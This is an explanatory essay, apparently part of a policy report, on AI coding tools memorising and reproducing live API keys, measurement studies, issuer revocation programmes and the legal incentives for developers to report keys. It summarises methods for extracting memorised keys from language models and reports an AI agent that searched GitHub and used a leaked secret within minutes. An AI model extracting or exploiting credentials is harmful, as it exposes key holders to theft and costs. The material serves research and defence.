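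In 2024, Nie and colleagues studied five open models, whose token probabilities anyone can read. The probabilities are usually low at the start of a memorised key, because many keys can follow an opening such as `AIza`, which begins every Google API key. After about five tokens, few memorised keys still fit, and the probabilities rise. By the tenth token, they were above 0.9 for all 100 real Google keys in the sample, while those of many invented keys were scattered between 0 and 0.9.

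A model can therefore store a key and still seldom print it. Suppose a key has fifteen tokens, and the model gives each of the first five a probability of 0.3 and each of the other ten a probability of 0.95. (These numbers are invented.) The chance of getting the whole key is

0.3⁵ × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.0015

or about one in 700, even when the user's code leads up to exactly the right place. Someone who already had the first five tokens would get the rest about 60% of the time.

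Nie and colleagues trained a simple classifier on these differences. When they applied it to output from StarCoder2, the model they had trained it on, 90% of the tokens it labelled as part of real keys were labelled correctly. On DeepSeek-Coder only 47% were, because that model had memorised a sample key ending in "EXAMPLE" that the classifier labelled as real. An AI developer would have to adjust such a classifier to its own model before relying on it.

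The researchers used the classifier to steer the five models and obtained 1,076 real keys from 1,200 prompts to each model. The largest group was again Stripe test keys. They then tried eight more types of key, with 100 prompts per type, and got 81 real keys from the five models together. Of these, 47 were Stripe keys for actual payments, 11 were AWS keys and none were GitHub personal access tokens. The researchers think the AWS number is low because the models had mostly memorised sample keys.

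Some of these keys may well have been live, but Nie and colleagues don't say how many of them a service accepted and how many they only found on GitHub.

### Tests of current tools

No published test appears to have counted the working keys in the output of a coding tool from 2025 or 2026. In June 2026, Meeus and colleagues cited the same three older studies on extracting secrets and personal data from code. *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation* (2026) still says that leaked credentials "may" follow when models train on public repositories.

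*Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs*, from September 2026, comes closest to answering this question. It reports that the researchers recovered credentials from three deployed systems, "spanning OpenAI and Claude Code", although they could see only the output text, not token probabilities. They collected answers from the commercial system, trained a small model on them and searched that model for keys. The abstract does not give the number of credentials recovered or the share that worked. Strings obtained this way need careful checking because the small model can also invent keys.

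In a controlled test, the same researchers trained open models on code containing known keys and then tried to extract the keys. This is a good way to compare extraction methods, but it can't measure how often a commercial tool prints a key that happened to be in its training data.

Current models memorise some code. Meeus and colleagues note that OpenAI retracted SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of bug-fixing, after it found that leading models reproduced the reference solutions almost word for word. Those solutions came from popular open-source projects, so the training data probably contained many copies of them. It probably contained far fewer copies of a key from one small weather program, so models are less likely to have memorised the key.

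OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026) reports GitGuardian's finding that in 2025 commits made with AI coding tools, notably Claude Code, leaked secrets at twice the rate of commits by human developers. GitGuardian had earlier sampled about 20,000 repositories where Copilot was active and found at least one leaked secret in 6.4% of them, compared with 4.6% of all public repositories.

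These figures don't show where the keys came from. A person may have pasted in a key before the tool did anything, and GitGuardian suggests that people who use coding assistants may be putting productivity ahead of security. Most of the keys were probably the users' own, since the tools constantly read their keys.

There is much better evidence that current tools emit working keys from their context than that they emit working keys memorised from training data. A developer that built a reporting system only for memorised keys might have very little to report.

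### Keys that were public already

One could also reasonably object to worrying about memorised keys at all, because most of them were public before the model trained on them, so a thief could have taken them without the tool.

The Copilot study supports this objection. To build their 900 prompts, the researchers first had to find 900 public files with keys in them. A thief who found those files could take the keys without using Copilot. The researchers also used GitHub's search to identify memorised keys, so all 200 they identified were still publicly available on GitHub.

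But the same search misses keys that have been deleted from GitHub, and the objection is weakest for those. If Dana deleted `forecast.py` after the model had trained on it, a search for the key would find nothing, and the researchers would conclude that the model had invented it. GitHub's search covers only the default branch of each project, not its history. Niu and colleagues say that without the training data it is infeasible to distinguish invented text from text that has since been deleted. Nie and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for older models, because people have had longer to delete things. Some of Copilot's other 2,502 strings may therefore have been real keys that were no longer on GitHub, and nobody outside the companies involved can tell how many.

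Lasso, a company that sells AI security products, found a related problem in Microsoft Copilot, a general assistant that is separate from GitHub Copilot. In August 2024 Lasso's researchers came across a claim that OpenAI was training on private GitHub repositories. The repository in question had once been public, and Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had indexed it. The researchers then checked one of Lasso's own repositories, which had briefly been public by mistake. ChatGPT sometimes acknowledged that the repository existed but gave none of its contents. Microsoft Copilot returned the contents, apparently from copies that Bing had stored.

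Lasso's *Wayback Copilot* (2025) reports that the company listed repositories that organisations had made public at some point in 2024 and searched for Bing's copies of those that were no longer accessible. It recovered data from 20,580 repositories and found more than 300 keys, tokens and other secrets in it. According to Lasso's press release, the affected organisations included IBM, Google, PayPal and Microsoft. Lasso advised them to revoke or replace any compromised keys, but gives no figure for how many still worked. Lasso found the secrets by scanning Bing's copies directly, so its total is not a count of secrets that Copilot printed.

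Microsoft rated the problem as low severity, though within two weeks it stopped people from opening the pages stored by Bing. For a while, Copilot could still read them. In January 2025, Lasso used Copilot to retrieve code from another repository that was no longer on GitHub.

Copilot was copying from stored pages, so this was retrieval rather than memorisation. Microsoft could end it by deleting those pages, but a memorised key stays in the model for as long as the model is in use. Still, the case shows that an AI tool can expose a key again after the key's holder has taken down the source. The objection also doesn't cover keys that reached the training data from private files.

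The objection also applies only to thieves. Omar isn't looking for keys, but if his tool supplies Dana's, his weather program will work and Dana will pay for his forecasts until someone notices. He may also publish the program, which would put the key back on GitHub after Dana removed it.

A model can also make public information easier to find. Niu and colleagues searched GitHub for the text of the prompts that had produced their 43 leaks, and only nine of those searches led to personal information. But someone looking for keys would search for the key's format, which works much better, so the comparison is more relevant to phone numbers than to credentials.

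If the original file is still public, the tool probably adds little danger, and a search of the training data would have found the key sooner. Monitoring the tool's output is most useful when the tool reveals a key that such a search has missed.

### What an AI developer could measure

Outsiders can test only a small number of responses. If a scan of *N* independent responses finds no live keys, the true rate *p* is, with 95% confidence, below about 3/*N*, because

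(1 − p)^N = 0.05 when p ≈ 3/N

If the Copilot researchers had been able to test every key and had found none that worked, their 8,127 suggestions would have ruled out only rates above about one working key per 2,700 suggestions. The actual limit would be weaker, since ten suggestions for the same file aren't independent. An AI developer that scanned 30 million responses and found no working keys could rule out rates above one per ten million responses. It would also be measuring what ordinary users receive, while outsiders have to use prompts designed to draw out keys.

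For each key it has found in the training data, the developer can also calculate the chance that the model would write the key after the code that came before it. It gives the model that code and multiplies the probabilities of the key's tokens. This works even if the chance is one in a billion and no user has ever seen the key. Outsiders can do the same with an open model if they have its training data, but not with most commercial tools, which provide only finished text.

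The developer would still depend on the issuers to tell it which keys are live, so it could start with the keys the model is most likely to print.

The developer could also measure how much exposure its tool adds. If it has kept the address of each source file, it can check whether the file is still public. Suppose issuers confirm that 12 keys from the tool's output were live, and nine of the source files are still public but three are gone. The tool may have made those three keys available again, although copies could survive in forks or on other sites. If no such keys appeared in many millions of responses, the developer could reasonably put its effort into searching the training data instead. No large AI developer appears to have published such figures.

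## Whether issuers act on the reports they receive

Reporting Dana's key does no good if Nimbus leaves it working. In July 2026, Truffle Security found 543,699 working keys in The Stack v3, Hugging Face's collection of GitHub code for training AI models. The scan could count only keys that nobody had revoked, and even a very good partner programme would leave some of those. The number therefore doesn't by itself show that GitHub's programme, which scans public repositories for its partners' credentials, is failing.

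### The live keys in The Stack v3

Truffle Security searched about 58 billion files from 224 million repositories. Hugging Face had finished collecting them on 7 August 2025 and kept only each project's default branch, normally its current version, without the history. Almost a year later, Truffle Security tested each candidate credential as it had in its scan of Hugging Face's datasets. The 543,699 credentials accounted for 1,103,438 separate exposures because many were in several files.

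The collection doesn't record when a key first appeared, so Truffle Security used the date the file was last changed, or the earliest such date if a key was in several files. By this measure, the median live key had been public for 784 days, and a tenth of live keys for more than six years. The oldest, an AWS key, dated from 2009. The true ages are probably greater, because an edit to any line of a file makes the leak look more recent.

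The company then grouped the keys by the protection that GitHub offered when they leaked.

| Date of the leak | GitHub's protection for public code | Keys still live | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 28 February 2023 | No free alerts for every repository | 245,959 | 45.2% |
| 28 February 2023 to 28 February 2024 | Free alerts and push protection for owners who turned them on | 97,897 | 18.0% |
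| From 29 February 2024 | Push protection on by default | 199,843 | 36.8% |

Push protection became generally available for public repositories only in May 2023, so for the first three months of the middle period most owners could get alerts about secrets but could not automatically block pushes containing them.

Push protection blocks an upload when GitHub recognises a secret in it, though the developer can override the block. GitHub says that having it on by default has stopped millions of secrets. Truffle Security estimates that push protection roughly halves the rate at which the credentials it covers reach public code.

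The last row of the table, which shows that almost 200,000 keys got through in about 17 months, need not contradict that estimate, because people were also publishing far more code. The collection has 451 million files last changed in 2014 and 10.4 billion last changed in 2024. Truffle Security found live keys at nearly the same rate over time, with 11.09 per million files from 2023 and 11.62 per million from the first seven months of 2025.

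By default, the block also leaves out 51.8% of the keys that are still live, because GitHub applies it only to formats precise enough to avoid rejecting harmless code. These are a little over 200 types from more than 180 issuers. GitHub blocks the largest category of live keys, Google Cloud service account credentials (69,041), but lets through the next two, MongoDB connection strings (51,067) and general Google API keys (33,343), unless an owner has chosen stricter settings.

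GitHub may well have told issuers about some of the 51.8% of keys that it didn't block, because it decides separately whether to block a format and whether to report it. Its *Secret scanning pattern updates and product improvements* lists the two decisions in separate columns.

### The missing denominator

Truffle Security's title says that nobody revoked these credentials, which is true of any credential that still works. A scan like this cannot count the keys that issuers did revoke, because a revoked key fails the test just as an invented one does. To judge the programme, one would need

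revoked ÷ (revoked + still live)

and the scan supplies only the number still live. If the 543,699 are what remains of 600,000 working keys, then issuers and holders have revoked about 9%. If they are what remains of ten million, the figure is about 95%.

The median age is misleading for the same reason. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 keys leak every day, and that issuers revoke 950 of them within an hour while the other 50 keep working for five years. After five years, about 91,000 keys would be live and half of them would be more than 900 days old, even though issuers had revoked 95% of leaked keys within an hour.

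Comparisons between years have the same weakness. Truffle Security found 3.72 live keys per million files from 2014, a third of the rate for 2025, and concluded that leaks have become more frequent. That may be right, but some of the difference must come from the older keys having had eleven more years in which to be revoked.

GitGuardian's count of leaks is a poor substitute for the missing total, because the two companies were counting different things. GitGuardian checks every new commit, including code that people later delete, and its total isn't restricted to secrets that worked. According to Sugue, the company has detected more than 83 million exposed secrets on public GitHub since 2018. The figure of 543,699 is only 0.7% of that, but the percentage means very little.

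It would be useful to know how many live credentials GitHub reported to each issuer, and how many of those had stopped working an hour, a day and a month later. The partner agreement lets issuers send GitHub most of this information but doesn't require them to, and GitHub doesn't appear to have published any that it has received. GitLab may not know much more, because in its diagram of the process the issuer's server replies "ACCEPTED" to a revocation request, which doesn't necessarily mean that the issuer has cancelled the key.

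Without these figures, nobody outside the companies can tell why a particular key stayed valid. GitHub may not have recognised it, or its issuer may not belong to the programme. A key that stayed valid counts against its issuer only if the issuer received a report about it, and even then the programme doesn't require issuers to revoke keys.

### Studies that started with a known number of keys

Some researchers have avoided part of the problem by following a fixed set of live keys. Leon's *74% of publicly leaked keys are never revoked* describes how Truffle Security watched GitHub's public feed of new commits for about three weeks in autumn 2023. It listed 10,000 live secrets and tested each one daily for 31 days. At the end, 74% still worked. Revocations usually happened in the first three days.

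The evidence doesn't fully support the title, because Truffle Security stopped testing after a month. The method probably also missed the fastest issuers, because the 10,000 included only keys that were live when the company first tested them. A key that its issuer had cancelled within seconds of the upload would have been left out.

Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live* comes closer to testing what happens after a report. In autumn 2025 the company scanned the code hosts GitLab and Bitbucket and found more than 22,000 live secrets. It disclosed them to users and partners, but 80.9% still worked six months later.

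That result is discouraging for a finder that reported what it found. But the total doesn't separate secrets reported to an issuer from those reported only to a user, so readers can't tell from it whether issuers ignored reports or never received them. It also includes many MongoDB connection strings, which usually have no issuer able to cancel them.

In the same study, AWS keys on GitHub were roughly four times as likely to be revoked as AWS keys on the other two hosts. This comparison is more informative because the issuer is the same in each case. Truffle Security attributes the difference to GitHub's partner programme, but it could have other causes. GitGuardian emails people who leak keys on GitHub, and more thieves watch GitHub, so some holders may learn of a leak from an unexpectedly high bill. Still, the difference is large, and it is the best sign so far that reports to an issuer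 lead to revocation.

Issuers also seem to differ a lot. Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, searched about ten million websites for credentials to 14 services and tested the ones they found. Four of the services show the range.

| Issuer | Strings in the right format | Live | Share live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram | 219 | 186 | 85% |
| Stripe | 654 | 277 | 42% |
| AWS | 1,515 | 283 | 19% |
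| OpenAI | 1,037 | 181 | 17% |

For issuers with distinctive formats, such as the last three, Demir and colleagues think most of the strings that failed were real keys that had already been revoked or replaced. If so, most of the OpenAI keys on these websites no longer worked when the researchers tested them, which fits OpenAI's policy of disabling keys it finds in public. But the table doesn't show who revoked a key, and some of the strings may have been sample keys. Telegram's very precise format also raises the share of its strings that worked, because few other strings match it by accident.

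Better figures may come from Truffle Security's new Secrets Revocation Program. The company's announcement refers to 1.4 million live secrets and issuers including Hugging Face, Notion, Vercel and Twilio. If the company published how many keys it sent to each issuer and how many still worked a month later, an AI developer would know which issuers were worth reporting to.

### Revoking, restricting, emailing or doing nothing

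Immediate revocation makes most sense when a stolen credential could be used to harm many people besides its owner. GitHub does this with its own tokens. Demir and colleagues found 119 live GitHub tokens on websites, which together gave access to 9,720 repositories, 4,270 of them private. Anyone with the tokens could change the code in all 9,720. One token belonged to a developer of software for radio transmitters that manufacturers around the world put in drones and toys. GitHub's email to the owner also includes a link for creating a new token, which makes replacement easy.

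Amazon has more reason to hesitate before revoking an AWS key, because a company's whole service may depend on it. Amazon therefore uses the quarantine described earlier, which it says is meant to limit fraud that leads to unauthorised charges.

Amazon's restrictions on exposed keys do seem to stop a good deal of ordinary theft. Unit 42's *CloudKeys in the Air* followed a group of attackers who automatically collected AWS keys from public GitHub repositories. To find out what the attackers would do with a key, the researchers had to remove the restrictions by hand. But according to The Next Web, Corey Quinn, a specialist in cloud costs, thinks a thief with a restricted key can still do serious and sometimes irreversible damage. Quinn based this on reading the policy and did not demonstrate an attack.

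Counts of live keys can also include quarantined ones. A restricted AWS key still authenticates, so a test like Truffle Security's records it as live even though Amazon has acted on it.

This probably explains only a minority of the live AWS keys. eSecurity Planet's *Thousands of Leaked AWS Access Keys Are Still Active* (2026) reports that 9,308 keys, or 88% of those in the company's study of leaked AWS keys, still worked. Amazon had restricted 929 active users, according to the security company Mind. Users and keys are different units, but Amazon seems to have restricted roughly a tenth of the live keys.

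Amazon may never have heard about many of the other leaked keys. The largest source of the keys was Hugging Face, not GitHub. AI developers regularly download data from Hugging Face, so they could report keys that the existing programme misses.

The UK's Ministry of Justice builds sensibly on Amazon's caution. Its *IAM Exposed Credential Detection and Response* describes how Amazon's warning about an exposed key triggers the ministry's own automatic response before any staff are involved. The ministry knows its own systems and has already decided what should happen, so Amazon doesn't have to guess what will break.

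Most customers have not prepared like this, which is usually why an issuer only sends an email. The Hacker News' *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break* (2026), an article promoting GitGuardian's products, explains why holders themselves hesitate to revoke keys. A security engineer can see that a key works but often can't tell which services depend on it. The developers who do know are busy with other work, and an alert that contains only a file path and the type of secret ends up in their backlog. According to the article, 64% of the valid secrets that GitGuardian found in 2022 still worked in January 2026. If the holder's own staff can't predict what revoking a key will break, Nimbus certainly can't, so it has an incentive to avoid blame for an outage by only emailing Dana, whose key may then keep working for years.

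Sometimes an issuer is right to do nothing about a report. Google's maps keys are supposed to be visible in the code of web pages. A key for Gemini, Google's AI model, can have the same format, but a stranger who copies it can run up a bill. Truffle Security gives this as the reason GitHub recognises Google API keys but doesn't block them. Unlike GitHub, Google can presumably look up what each key is allowed to do, so an AI developer should leave the judgement to Google. The developer should also expect Google to ignore many of the reports, because the web pages used to train models contain many maps keys.

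Holders also call other keys harmless, sometimes without good reason. One company told Demir and colleagues that it had published an AWS key on purpose, because the key could only add data to a single stream and a safer design would have cost more. But several others who called their keys harmless did not know how much the keys allowed.

### Telling the holder instead

Since 2017, GitGuardian has emailed the author of any public commit that contains a secret, who may not be the key's holder. By November 2026 it had sent 11.9 million alerts to 5.9 million developers, Sugue reports. About 90% of the valid secrets were still active a week after the alert. Results were also poor in earlier years. TechRadar's *Millions of secrets and auth keys were leaked on GitHub last year* reports that 1.8% of the recipients of 1.8 million emails responded by removing the secret from their code.

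GitGuardian acknowledges some of the reasons a leaked key may stay valid. The person who leaked it may delete it from GitHub without revoking it, may have left the company that owns it, or may be a contractor who doesn't know what to do.

A leaked key from xAI, the company behind the Grok models, still worked almost two months after an alert went to an xAI email address. According to GitGuardian, its software found the key in a settings file on public GitHub on 2 March 2025 and emailed the person who had committed the file. Nobody at GitGuardian looked further, because the alert was one of hundreds. When an independent researcher, Philippe Caturegli, later announced on LinkedIn that he had found the key, it still gave access to unreleased Grok models and private ones, including one with SpaceX in its name.

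GitGuardian then spent several hours looking for a security contact at xAI and wrote on 30 April to the best address it could find. xAI replied twelve hours later, asking GitGuardian to send the report through its bug bounty programme, which pays researchers for finding flaws. Within a few more hours, somebody had deleted the repository and revoked the key without telling GitGuardian.

xAI issued the key and apparently also employed the author, so it could have cancelled the key at any time in those two months. An automatic endpoint like those GitHub's partners run would have avoided both the unread email and the bug bounty form.

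Demir and colleagues had more success with holders, and their measurement is the most careful. They looked for security contacts at the affected websites and sent 9,746 emails. More than half bounced, but after more searching by hand they reached about 71% of the organisations. The emails suggested both removing the key from the website and revoking it, and the researchers sent a reminder after a week.

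Of the 1,175 live keys that the researchers could keep testing, holders had revoked about 26% after two weeks, leaving 865 live, and 44% after 172 days, leaving 660. They were quicker to hide the keys, and the number of exposures on the websites fell by half in two weeks, from 1,405 to 706. By day 172 it had risen to 1,019, probably because some holders accidentally published keys again.

The study had no comparison group of holders who received no email, so some of these keys would have stopped working anyway. Results also varied widely by service. In two weeks, holders revoked 55% of the AWS keys but only one Telegram key and one Bitly key. A supplier to a country's main banks revoked its keys, which had given access to the banks' software, even though it never replied to the researchers.

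Personal contact can work much faster. When Truffle Security found a GitHub token with administrator rights over the Apache and Astronomer organisations, it told both organisations, and they revoked the token within hours. In the leak at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, nine automatic alerts to the person responsible had no effect. After GitGuardian's researchers contacted people directly, the repository was offline within 26 hours. But taking it offline didn't revoke the keys, and one of them still worked after the press had covered the leak.

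Emails to website owners got 44% of keys revoked in about six months, while Truffle Security's reports to users and partners got 19% revoked in the same time. These figures don't show that holders respond better than issuers, because the websites belonged largely to working businesses and many of the code repositories were probably abandoned. A fair comparison would require dividing similar keys at random between the two channels, and nobody appears to have done this.

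For an AI developer, the practical argument for writing to the issuer is stronger than the statistical one. Nimbus can identify a key's owner, which the developer often can't do, so even if Nimbus only sends an email, the email goes to the right person.

### How soon strangers try an exposed key

A slow response matters more if thieves use leaked credentials quickly. Most of the recent evidence on their speed comes from security companies and from very small tests. In one test described by the consultancy Xebia, an employee deliberately published an AWS key on GitHub that could only list a single storage folder. Amazon automatically restricted the key after 67 seconds, and somebody began using it 13 seconds later. Amazon's email arrived 36 seconds after that, too late for the employee to prevent the first use despite waiting for the email.

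Truffle Security ran a similar test with decoy AWS keys, which alert their creator when anyone tries them, on three hosts. In the first hour, the key on GitHub was used 43 times and the one on GitLab twice. Nobody used the key on Bitbucket for 48 hours. GitHub publishes a live feed of new commits that any software can follow, while the other two hosts are harder to monitor. Not all of the 43 uses came from thieves, because researchers and security companies also test keys they find, but a thief could have been just as quick.

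The five-minute theft by an AI agent, mentioned earlier, was timed from when the agent started searching GitHub rather than from when the secret leaked. The secret might have been there for years. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026), which GitGuardian sponsored, attributes the case to Microsoft's security researchers. When some of the agent's requests failed because they used the wrong version of Microsoft's interface, it corrected them in about 28 seconds without human help. The case is good evidence that an old key can still be valuable to a thief, since the agent searched for whatever was available.

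For memorised credentials, whether the issuer revokes the key matters more than how fast it does so, because most of these credentials come from old public files. Any software that was monitoring GitHub when Dana uploaded `forecast.py` will have tried the key long before a model memorised it, so a few hours' delay at Nimbus makes little difference. Nimbus still needs to cancel the key before another thief finds it. An issuer that reliably revokes within a week is therefore more useful here than one that replies in a second but only sends an email.

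Speed matters much more for a key that reached the model from private data. If Omar uploads his program with such a key in it, strangers may try the key within two minutes, and a report the AI developer sends the next morning will be too late.

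## What changes when the finder trained its model on the credential

When GitHub finds Dana's key in a repository, it can tell Nimbus where the key is. An AI developer that trained a model on the key can often tell Nimbus more, because it can use its index of the training data to find every file there that contains the key. Suppose the index lists 14 copies: Dana's `forecast.py`, eleven forks and two tutorials. The developer can send Nimbus all 14 addresses, and the number of copies roughly indicates how many strangers have had the chance to take the key.

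The dates may be more useful than the addresses. If the developer collected `forecast.py` on 3 March 2024, strangers could already read the key that day, so Dana knows that checking last month's logs is not enough.

The developer can also search the rest of Dana's project, which may contain a database password in another file or a payment key that the model has never printed. A scanner that checks the output on Omar's screen finds only the one string. The developer can check which of its models repeat the Nimbus key, using the calculation described earlier. If last year's model would write the key once in 700 tries and this year's almost never, the developer knows that last year's needs a filter. If the developer keeps past responses, it can also count the users who received the key.

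Outsiders can seldom find out any of this. In *Does Your Neural Code Completion Model Use My Code?*, Wan, Wan and colleagues (2024) tried to tell from a model's output whether a particular piece of code had been in its training data. They trained imitation models on files they had chosen, then used those models' rankings of likely next tokens to train a classifier to distinguish code a model had been trained on from other code. The classifier was right 84% of the time for an older type of model and 73% for CodeGPT, a small one. For the larger CodeGen and StarCoder, the researchers found it difficult to detect whether code had been in the training data. Today's commercial tools reveal less about their token probabilities, so detection is probably no easier with them.

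If a model outputs an exact copy of a long random key, it was very probably trained on that key. The output is therefore good evidence for anyone with a grievance about the training data, which gives the developer a motive not to disclose it.

### Why the developer might keep quiet

Copyright probably doesn't protect Dana's key, since a random string involves no creative choice, but it can protect the program that contains the key. An AI developer that reports a memorised key admits that `forecast.py` or a copy of it was in the training data, and that the model stores part of the file exactly.

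Programmers who sue AI companies want evidence of this kind. Wan and colleagues cite the litigation over GitHub's Copilot to explain why people ask whether a model was trained on their code. They give an example in which Copilot, asked to transpose a sparse matrix, wrote a function closely resembling one by the programmer Tim Davis. In 2024, a US judge in one of the Copilot lawsuits, *Doe v. GitHub*, dismissed a claim about the removal of copyright information, largely because the plaintiffs had not shown that Copilot reproduced their code identically. The plaintiffs appealed. A file of reports to issuers, each recording an exact reproduction, might help such plaintiffs, although twenty characters are a very small part of any program.

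The law on memorisation is unsettled in Europe too. In November 2025, the High Court in London held that Stability AI's image model was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because it did not store them. A week later, in a case that the music rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI, a Munich court held that song lyrics a model had memorised counted as copies inside the model. The results differ partly because the courts made different findings about what the models had stored. A developer's report that its own model had memorised a key would be directly relevant to such a finding.

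In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, advised that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data is insignificant. A developer that had reported somebody's personal credential from its model's output would find it hard to argue that the model meets this standard.

Reports also reveal some of what was in the training data. The EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but not a list of files. A thousand reports with file addresses would give issuers a sample of that list, and some issuers compete with the developer.

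The easiest way for a developer to avoid all this is not to search its corpus for keys, because then it has no list that a court could demand. Courts do demand records from AI developers. In the case that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company to hand over 20 million chat logs with users' identities removed.

An example with invented numbers shows how badly the incentives can line up. Suppose a search lets a developer report 12 live keys, each of which would otherwise have had a 5% chance of costing its holder $50,000. On average, the reports save the holders

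12 × 0.05 × $50,000 = $30,000

The search costs the developer $5,000, and there is one chance in 10,000 that the reports lose it a billion-dollar lawsuit. Its expected cost is

$5,000 + $1,000,000,000 / 10,000 = $105,000

The developer pays this sum and receives none of the $30,000. The billion-dollar figure is plausible. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books, though that dispute was about how the company had obtained the books, not memorisation.

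### What silence can cost

A developer that finds a key and doesn't report it also takes a legal risk. Courts in the US and England don't usually require people to protect strangers from third parties, but they make exceptions for those who helped to create the danger. A company whose tool reveals Dana's working key is closer to that exception than a security firm that only came across the key. No court appears to have decided whether the exception covers such a company.

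Whatever the law requires, an AI developer's silence about some of the keys it finds in its training data would be very hard to defend, especially if someone later stole the data those keys protect. One credential that Truffle Security found on Hugging Face gave access to personal data on about 3.7% of the world's population, or roughly 300 million people, by Ayrey's estimate.

EU law may also impose a reporting deadline. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that becomes aware of a personal data breach generally has 72 hours to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The law is unsettled on whether a model's output of a memorised credential counts as such a breach.

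Deliberate ignorance isn't a reliable defence, even under a rule that depends on awareness. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court treated a company as knowing a fact because it believed the fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Courts might not extend this reasoning to training data, and a developer that merely fails to search has done less to avoid knowledge than that company did. Still, after the published scans of Common Crawl and Hugging Face, no large AI developer can plausibly claim that it had no reason to suspect its corpus contained live keys.

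Outsiders may also find the problem first, which can be expensive. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes an experiment in which the industrial security company Dragos put unique web links and decoy credentials into about two million prompts and sent them to AI services. *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that thieves had been copying data from three inference providers, companies that run AI models for others, and that none of the three knew until the researchers told them. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to such providers, removed three of them. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that it also withdrew 125 endpoints from its list for customers who want no data retained. Leaked prompts are a different failure from memorised keys, but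 a company would face much the same commercial penalty if somebody else discovered either one first.

Reporting can go rather well by comparison. Truffle Security shared its findings with Hugging Face before publishing them, and Ayrey writes that Hugging Face cooperated closely. Hugging Face's chief technology officer, Julien Chaumond, also contributed code to Truffle Security's scanner.

AI developers also issue keys themselves, including the xAI key that stayed live for two months, which gives them a more selfish reason to want a working system. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports that hackers have been stealing AI access tokens for "LLM-jacking", which means running models at somebody else's expense. If OpenAI's tools print an Anthropic key and OpenAI reports it, Anthropic and its customer benefit while OpenAI takes the legal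 risk. The same is true in reverse, so two developers that promised to report each other's keys could both gain overall. This incentive doesn't extend to Nimbus, which has no coding tool and nothing to offer in return.

### GitHub as host, reporter and toolmaker

Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub host the code, run the largest partner programme and sell Copilot, so they could trace a memorised key better than anyone else. If Copilot wrote Dana's key for Omar, GitHub could look for `forecast.py` among the repositories it hosts, see whether Dana had deleted the file, and check whether it had already reported the key to Nimbus. A key that GitHub reported in 2023 but that was never revoked and still works in 2026 would be a different problem from one that GitHub's scanner missed.

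The group also has the most to lose from an embarrassing count of revealed credentials, and the programme's present terms would help it keep that count private. GitHub's partner agreement requires issuers to treat the data they receive as confidential and forbids them to analyse it for trends in how secrets are used. If GitHub extended the programme to Copilot's output under the same terms, Nimbus could cancel the keys and email their holders, but on an ordinary reading it could not publish how many of its keys Copilot had revealed. If it did, GitHub could end the agreement at once.

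Information flows more freely from issuers to GitHub. GitHub may use issuers' feedback to develop and improve any of its products, including Copilot. It may also share issuers' patterns with its affiliates, which include Microsoft, while rival AI developers have to wait until GitHub releases software containing the patterns under an open licence. GitHub probably wrote these terms to improve its scanner, and nothing suggests that it has used them to give Copilot an advantage. But if keys revealed by Copilot ever go through the programme, GitHub should at least let issuers publish totals for them.

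Google and Amazon combine roles too, since both make coding tools and issue keys to their own clouds. When either company's tool reveals one of that company's keys, the company can cancel the key without reporting it. Dana would be safe, but nobody outside the company could count the case.

### Whether a finder may try the key

A finder could check whether a key works by trying it, but this is legally risky. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. § 1030) makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and thereby obtain information. Using Dana's key to read Dana's files would clearly fall under this provision. A cautious test retrieves much less, perhaps only the account name, and lawyers can argue about whether learning that a key works counts as obtaining information through access.

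They can also argue about authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court asked whether the gates to a system were up or down for a particular user, but left open whether contracts and policies count as gates or only technical barriers do. A leaked key is an awkward case because it opens the technical gate to someone neither Dana nor Nimbus meant to let in.

Since 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Act. That policy doesn't prevent a private company from suing. An AI developer that tested thousands of keys partly to measure its own product might also struggle to show that the testing was good-faith security research.

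The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is stricter in that an attempt to gain access doesn't have to succeed. Section 1 applies to anyone who causes a computer to perform any function, intending to gain access that they know is unauthorised. A developer that tried Dana's key after Nimbus had cancelled it might therefore still commit the offence. The Act provided no defence for well-meaning researchers, but in December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was working on one.

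Directive 2013/40/EU requires EU countries to punish unauthorised access that infringes a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. Countries apply the rule differently, and the fact that a password was readable isn't necessarily an excuse. In January 2024 a court in Jülich, Germany, fined a programmer €3,000 for getting into a company's customer database with a password stored in plain text in the company's own software. A regional court upheld the conviction later that year.

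Truffle Security has tested hundreds of thousands of strangers' keys and written openly about it, apparently without legal trouble. That is somewhat reassuring, but a large AI developer is a more attractive defendant than a small security company, especially if its own tool revealed the keys.

None of this arises when Nimbus checks the key, because Nimbus controls access to its own service. Sending the key to Nimbus also looks legally safe. The US Act's ban on trafficking in passwords requires an intent to defraud, and the EU directive's ban on distributing access codes requires an intention that someone use them to commit an offence. A developer that sends a key to its issuer for cancellation intends neither. If it sends the key to the wrong company by mistake, it probably still commits no crime under these provisions, but it exposes the key to one more stranger.

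### When a credential is personal data

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. Dana's key looks like a random string to the AI developer, but Nimbus can look it up and find Dana's name.

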